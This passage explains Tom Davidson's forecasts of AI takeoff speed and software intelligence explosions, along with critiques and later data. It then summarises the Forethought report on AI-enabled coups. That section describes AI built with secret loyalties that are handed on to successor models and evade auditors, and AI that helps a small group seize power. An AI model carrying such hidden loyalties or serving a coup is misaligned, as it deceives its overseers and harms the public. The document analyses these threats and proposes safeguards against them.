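Finally, Epoch ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn randomly from between Davidson's cautious and aggressive values. It redrew the inputs whenever a combination implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This removed many combinations that paired a wide gap with an easily trained AGI. The median gap fell to 3.3 orders of magnitude and the median takeoff to about four years. Allowing for the chance that AI research is easier to automate than other work shortened the median takeoff to three years.

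| Years from 20% to 100% | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main simulation | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Lower training requirements | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Davidson's own beliefs | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |

The simulated takeoff times come only from runs in which AGI arrives before 2100. In the main simulation, the median year for full automation is 2043, but more than a tenth of the runs do not reach full automation this century. The second row uses a median training requirement of about 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36, which also brings the median year forward to 2034. Davidson's own range for takeoff is wider than the simulation's. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because of possible sudden jumps in ability, and otherwise lengthened takeoff by about 30% to allow for practical delays.

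Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast has a median of 2053 with the same assumptions about how much compute AGI needs. Davidson's date is ten years earlier because his model includes AI helping with research before it reaches human level, and because he expects spending on training to grow faster. He also assumes developers can make up for a smaller training run by having the trained AI use more compute on each task. OpenAI had found that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as using a model 30 times larger. Including this trade-off makes his best-guess date for full automation about five years earlier.

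Davidson expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, within a year of AGI unless people deliberately slow down. His reasoning rests on a rough calculation. If 20,000 researchers take two years to double the efficiency of AI software, a doubling requires 40,000 researcher-years. Suppose that by the time AGI exists, it requires 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. A developer that spent four months training AGI with 10^32 FLOP could use a tenth of the same chips to run about 100 million copies. If the copies could divide the work perfectly, they would finish in about two weeks. Davidson estimates that the first doubling would take about a month. His estimate depends on whether research still advances when the number of researchers grows without a matching increase in chips for experiments, a question he returned to in later work.

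### Objections to the model

Davidson acknowledges several limitations. The model leaves out training data, which would slow takeoff if good data are hard to obtain and speed it up if they are easy to obtain. It assumes no delay between developing an AI system and using it. Including a delay would postpone AI's help with research, making AGI later and takeoff slower, although the delay might shrink as AI improves. The model also assumes that abilities rise smoothly with effective compute. A sudden jump could take AI from partial to full automation quickly even if the gap between them is wide, and Davidson puts the chance of a jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress at about 6%.

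Trent Kannegieter's *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* presents five arguments for later dates. Kannegieter expects training data to get worse as AI-written text fills the internet and publishers withdraw their work. He argues that no amount of compute would give 2020-era models the abstract reasoning that many jobs require. He also thinks automation would raise output less than Davidson assumes, partly because firms will replace a good worker with a slightly worse program if it is cheaper. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where one company makes most of the world's advanced chips, would add about 20 months to the delay.

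Kannegieter's remaining argument is the easiest to put into the model. Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because they duplicate one another's work. Davidson raises research effort to the power 0.7, so a doubling yields 62% more progress. Kannegieter cites studies that support a power of 0.2 or less, and a power of 0.1 would reduce the gain to 7%. With the online model's best-guess settings, changing the power from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation from 2040 to 2045. A commenter who tried other settings found a delay of two or three years.

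Davidson replied that his forecasts of research spending already reflected how fast the number of capable researchers could grow, so some of the penalty in those studies would count the same problem twice. Later human recruits also tend to be less able than the first, while extra copies of an AI are equally able. He conceded that his assumptions about economic growth were unrealistic, but thought the share of output invested in AI mattered more than total output. He expected many of the reasoning failures to fade as models grew. Kannegieter's evidence of those failures comes from models such as GPT-4, and AI has improved greatly since then, so the evidence no longer gives much reason to expect a delay.

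The blogger Scott Alexander accepted Davidson's central point that progress can be gradual and still very fast, but he was more suspicious of the dates. He argued that forecasters with many uncertain inputs tend to adjust them until the answer looks sensible, and that 2043 was close to what people in the field already believed. Cotra had by then moved her own estimate to 2040, so a model that added AI's help with research should have given a date before that. When Alexander tried the online version, he could change the date easily but found the late acceleration hard to remove. It disappeared when he made extra researchers almost useless, made bottlenecks extremely severe, or switched to the cautious settings.

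Some of the model's behaviour comes from how its formulas link the inputs. It derives the compute needed for every level of automation from the AGI requirement and the gap. Raising the AGI requirement to 10^39 FLOP while leaving the requirement for 20% automation at 10^32 lowers the requirement for automating 5% of tasks from about 10^30.6 to 10^29.5, although nothing about the easy tasks has changed. Investors then "wake up" about two and a half years earlier.

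The AGI requirement is the input that matters most. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who called the work the best model of takeoff, reran the model with a requirement of 3 × 10^29. In his version, AI automates 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and runaway progress begins in mid-2028. Another participant in the discussion thought that safety researchers typically favoured about 10^31. Davidson writes in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that if that were his median, he would give about a 40% chance to a takeoff shorter than a year.

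### Checking the inputs against later data

Davidson assumed that, before wake-up, the algorithms relevant to AGI double in efficiency every 2.5 years. He took this figure from Bio Anchors and called it conservative, since most measurements in particular fields gave doubling times of one to two years. His first report had used an OpenAI image-recognition result, from Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), that amounts to a doubling every 16 months.

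Later estimates of software progress are higher still. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives a threefold improvement a year, which is a doubling every seven or eight months. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many benchmarks on a single scale to compare models tested on different ones. They estimated about a sixfold gain a year, or a doubling in under five months. In Davidson's median results, software reaches that rate less than two years before full automation. This suggests that he started the software term much too low, though it does not show that full automation is so close.

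Davidson estimated that a less conservative assumption would bring AGI forward by two to five years and shorten takeoff. In the simple calculation, replacing the 2.2-year doubling with a sixfold yearly gain, and changing nothing else, raises the average speed from 0.5 to about 1.1 orders of magnitude a year. Crossing the gap then takes about three and a half years instead of eight, assuming AI does none of the research. With a threefold gain, it takes just under five years. Davidson was cautious because progress on benchmarks may overstate progress towards AGI, but this concern is weaker for a measure that covers many benchmarks.

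The model treats better software as a fixed multiplier, which may also understate its value. The reviewer pointed to evidence that the transformer, the design behind current language models, has a larger advantage over an older type of network as compute increases. If that trend continued from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP, this one improvement would be about 150 times more valuable than the model allows, and AGI would be correspondingly easier to reach.

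Davidson's hardware assumption has held up better. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites growth of about 1.3 times a year in the compute a dollar buys, which is a doubling every 2.6 years. But construction times may become a constraint. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives examples of very large data centres that take two to five years to build, and a figure of about two years for a major upgrade to a chip factory. Such delays would slow the growth of training runs, postponing AGI and lengthening takeoff.

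Investors moved sooner than Davidson expected. In his central scenario, they sharply increase their spending on AI around 2034, but work began in 2024 on a data centre campus in Abilene, Texas, that is planned to draw 1.2 gigawatts. An earlier surge in spending makes AGI arrive sooner. It may also lengthen takeoff, because companies could use up the easy increases in training spending before AI reaches the 20% mark.

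The assumption of smooth progress is harder to judge. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI ability began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This increase in pace is far smaller than the jump Davidson thought could carry AI across the whole gap, but it fits his expectation that developers would get more from their models by letting them run for longer on a problem, the trade-off that had shortened his timelines by five years.

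## Work at Forethought: AI that speeds up AI research, and AI-enabled coups

In the 2023 simulation, chips and software improve while spending grows. Building a chip factory takes years, whereas a developer can put a better algorithm onto its existing chips almost at once. At Forethought, Davidson has studied whether AI that does all AI research could keep speeding up software progress without any more chips, which he calls a software intelligence explosion.

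### When progress speeds itself up

The answer depends mainly on r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software counts as having doubled when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI, or when another improvement helps research just as much.

Suppose r is 1.25, as in the 2023 simulation. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/1.25), or 1.74, times as much work as the one before. But if AI does the research, the previous doubling has also doubled the workforce, so the next takes only 1.74/2 = 0.87 times as long. The general formula for this ratio is

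2^(1/r − 1).

At r = 0.8 the ratio is 1.19 and progress slows down. The dividing line between slowing down and speeding up is r = 1. If r stayed above 1 forever, software would become infinitely good in a finite time, which is impossible, so r must fall as software approaches its physical limits.

In March 2025 Davidson and Daniel Eth argued that r could be high enough for progress to accelerate. That August, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated how far and how fast progress would go. Both papers draw heavily on Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024). The best data come from computer vision, where each doubling of research effort came with about 1.4 doublings of training efficiency. Davidson and Houlden adjusted this figure to account for how conditions would differ in a software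 intelligence explosion.

| Adjustment | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting figure from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| The supply of compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to design new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

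They use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 around the final figure and put the chance that progress initially accelerates at about 60%. The estimate is sensitive to the adjustment in the second row, where they doubled r as a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest multiplying it by 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Using 1.7 would bring the final figure to about 1.0, the dividing line. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* raises a similar problem with estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, which fall on both sides of 1 and rest on poor data about research effort and results.

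### How much progress in a year

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens once AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They expect software progress to speed up immediately by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They based this estimate partly on surveys of AI researchers and partly on calculations, one of which gives 15. In that calculation, the extra copies multiply progress by only 2.8, because they duplicate one another's work and share the same chips, and the faster thinking multiplies it by another 5.5.

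After that jump, r determines whether progress continues to accelerate. They assume that software could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits. In about 60% of simulations, AI advances in under a year by at least as much as it would in three years at the recent pace. In about 20%, it advances by at least ten years' worth.

The first result depends more on the initial jump than on acceleration. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, so eight years of software progress count as four years of AI progress. An eightfold speed-up that held steady for a year would therefore pass the three-year mark, even if r were exactly 1. Acceleration is also weaker in their simulation than in the simple formula, because they allow for crowding among researchers and a fixed supply of compute. With their median inputs, each doubling initially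 takes about 97% as long as the one before.

One reader in the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* worried that the formal presentation would make guesses look like evidence, since some inputs came from asking five employees of AI companies. Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They are least sure how far software is from its limits. For part of that estimate, they take a rule for the best balance between a model's size and its training data, apply it to the human brain, and conclude that the brain learns from far too little data for its size. In Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson's colleague James Tillman doubts this reasoning, which implies that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years.

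Ege Erdil, who gave even odds of explosive growth in a 2023 review, is more sceptical about a software intelligence explosion. He and Matthew Barnett doubt that one would last for more than one order of magnitude of progress, while Davidson and Houlden expect at least several.

### Scarce compute, retraining and data

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and in this scenario the supply is fixed. Epoch AI made this objection with the same kind of formula that Davidson used for bottlenecks in the economy. If research labour and compute have equal weight, then even unlimited labour can speed up progress by no more than

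2^(−1/ρ), for ρ below zero.

Data on American manufacturing suggest that ρ is about −0.4, which would limit the speed-up to about sixfold. At −0.2 the limit is 32-fold, and at zero there is no limit.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson argues that data from factories are a poor guide to whether compute will limit AI research. Economists typically observe the ratio of labour to machinery changing by about a factor of two, while automated research could change the ratio of labour to compute by many orders of magnitude. The factory data also reflect increases in the number of workers, whereas AI researchers would become smarter and faster too. And when algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments of a given quality on the same chips.

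A sceptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that better algorithms do not let researchers run more of them. Davidson replies that algorithms have kept improving over the past decade even though the world's compute can support fewer such experiments, because the largest runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute. This is a good reply to the claim that large experiments already hold back progress, but the number of large experiments could still limit progress once research labour is a thousand times more plentiful.

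Davidson thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which would mean that scarce compute would do little to slow the early part of an explosion but could stop it later. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow by five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. His later simulation with Houlden assumes that ρ is zero, which leaves out the hard limit he considers plausible.

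A smaller problem is that a developer may have to train each new generation of AI from scratch, which takes months. In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson calculates that the explosion would take about twice as long if the first training run lasts 30 days and three times as long if it lasts 100. Progress could still accelerate, because better algorithms also shorten later training runs.

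The remaining objection is that AI may run short of useful data. Today's models learn from huge amounts of human writing and from experts' demonstrations, but no human could demonstrate superhuman research. New techniques would also lack the millions of explanations and examples from which models learned existing ones. In a September 2026 Forethought article, Davidson accepts that both problems would slow progress, but argues that they would make each step harder by roughly the same proportion. Each step can then still be shorter than the one before, even if every step takes 50% longer.

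He concedes more about algorithms, such as the transformer, that work well only in large training runs. If algorithms would improve half as fast without growth in training compute, r would be half as large, and he says this could very plausibly block the explosion. Halving his median of 1.2 gives 0.6, well below the dividing line. However, the fifth row of the table already cuts r by almost half for a similar reason, so halving it again might count the same problem twice.

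### Evidence from 2026

AI companies now provide some direct evidence. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI was completing 26% of its internal R&D with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. In November METR, which evaluates AI models, published an assessment based partly on Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

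In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says METR's report made him expect full automation of AI research much sooner and think an intelligence explosion somewhat more likely. He explains the second change through a feedback loop in which better AI provides more research labour, which leads to more effective research and then to better AI.

He changed his mind most about how much research labour better AI provides. Anthropic's models had improved by about two years' worth of ordinary progress, and he would not have expected that to add so much labour. He became only slightly less worried that compute would limit progress. The pace of progress doubled although training compute was growing no faster than before, which is evidence against the view that extra labour barely helps. But a twofold speed-up is compatible even with the sixfold limit from manufacturing data, so it can't show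 whether progress would stall later. He also thinks a given amount of research produces somewhat more progress than he had believed, because some of the acceleration seems to have come from progress becoming easier. He concludes that it "could still go either way".

### Why coups have needed supporters

A software intelligence explosion would make a small lead much more valuable. If the leading company made three years of progress in one year, a rival six months behind would trail by the amount of progress that previously took about 18 months. According to GovAI's paper, a decisive lead could severely weaken the checks and balances within and between states, companies and branches of government.

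Davidson had examined that danger with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They ask whether a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power illegitimately, including in an established democracy. They consider AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as military research, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers.

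Even a dictator depends on soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the government, and millions of workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. In established democracies, soldiers are generally loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so a would-be dictator has trouble finding the first supporters. Strikes and civil disobedience can also bring down a new regime. If AI could do the work of all these soldiers, officials and workers, a leader might no longer need anyone's consent.

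A coup would not require a fully automated army. Some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters stopped other units from intervening. After taking power, a leader could replace even the original supporters with AI, and so would not depend on allies as leaders usually do.

### Three ways AI could concentrate power

The most direct danger is that institutions openly build AI to obey their leaders, which can happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's hypothetical scenarios, a government buys robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first. In another, a company trains its AI engineers to follow any legal instruction because stricter ethical rules would reduce productivity. Leaders have legitimate authority, and competent people can disagree about what is legal in a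 constitutional crisis, so it is hard to write rules that block a coup without making the AI less useful for ordinary work.

AI could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. Davidson and his co-authors worry most about senior people at AI companies. They thought it would have been very difficult in 2025 to give a prominent AI system such a loyalty unnoticed, because the work would have involved many people. Once AI does most of the development, far fewer people would be able to notice. Each generation of AI could then pass the loyalty on to the next, long before an army or government bought and tested the product. Better AI should also improve detection, but outside auditors might have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting, or too little access to its models and training data.

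Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI. Rising costs could leave fewer companies at the frontier, and a government might merge the remaining ones into a single national project. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them, and in an intelligence explosion, those months would put the internal models far ahead of the public ones. Executives could also keep dangerous abilities for themselves. Exclusive access would make the other dangers worse, for example by helping a leader hide a secret loyalty or win political support for obedient military AI.

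The evidence for these claims comes from historical comparisons and hypothetical scenarios. Past coups support the idea that coups need cooperation, but none shows what happens when machines can provide it. The argument also depends on how societies replace human workers, since replacing people who might refuse an illegal order removes a safeguard only if the AI would obey it. A well-designed AI soldier could be harder to recruit for a coup than a human one. Davidson and his co-authors accept that AI will not obey leaders unquestioningly by default, and they expect pressure to make it follow the law. But they fear that leaders' influence, rushed deployment and ambiguous rules will weaken that pressure.

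### Proposed safeguards

The co-authors want AI developers to adopt rules that forbid their systems from helping with coups or inserting secret loyalties into other AI. They want independent groups to test whether the systems follow those rules and audit them for hidden loyalties, and they want security measures to apply to a company's own executives as well as outsiders. They also recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no one person can direct enough of it to seize power.

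They also recommend that developers share their most capable AI with several independent bodies, and that governments avoid a single national AI project unless other risks make one necessary. This is the most difficult part of their advice. A national project might make it easier to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rival states, but also give its leaders the exclusive access that the report warns about. Sharing AI with courts, legislatures and auditors reduces that problem, but each additional organisation with access is another place someone could steal it from.

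Davidson and his co-authors acknowledge that a leader powerful enough to attempt a coup could abolish the safeguards. But they argue that one person could not remove every safeguard without help, and that many leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity. Powerful people who don't know who would end up in control also have a reason to support limits in advance. That reason is strongest while several companies and institutions have similar power, which is an argument for acting before anyone has a large lead.

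Some of these ideas have support from people in the industry. GovAI's paper, written by Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, among others, recommends placing auditors inside AI companies, ensuring that AI follows the law, and giving citizens and branches of government the means to detect and contest unlawful uses of AI. These are proposals to policymakers, and a company can endorse them without accepting limits on its own executives.

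Since the report, Davidson has written several articles about related problems. In January 2026, Forethought published his *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, about protecting AI training data from tampering. In March it published *The importance of AI character* and *AI should (sometimes) be proactively prosocial*, both written with the philosopher William MacAskill. *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* followed in April, and *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* in October.

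An AI's character matters for coups because an AI that replaces soldiers or officials may have to refuse an order that its commander insists is legal. The coups report notes that people may be reluctant to trust AI with such judgements. An AI that refuses too readily could paralyse a legitimate government in an emergency, but one that always accepts its commander's reading of the law would not protect against a coup.
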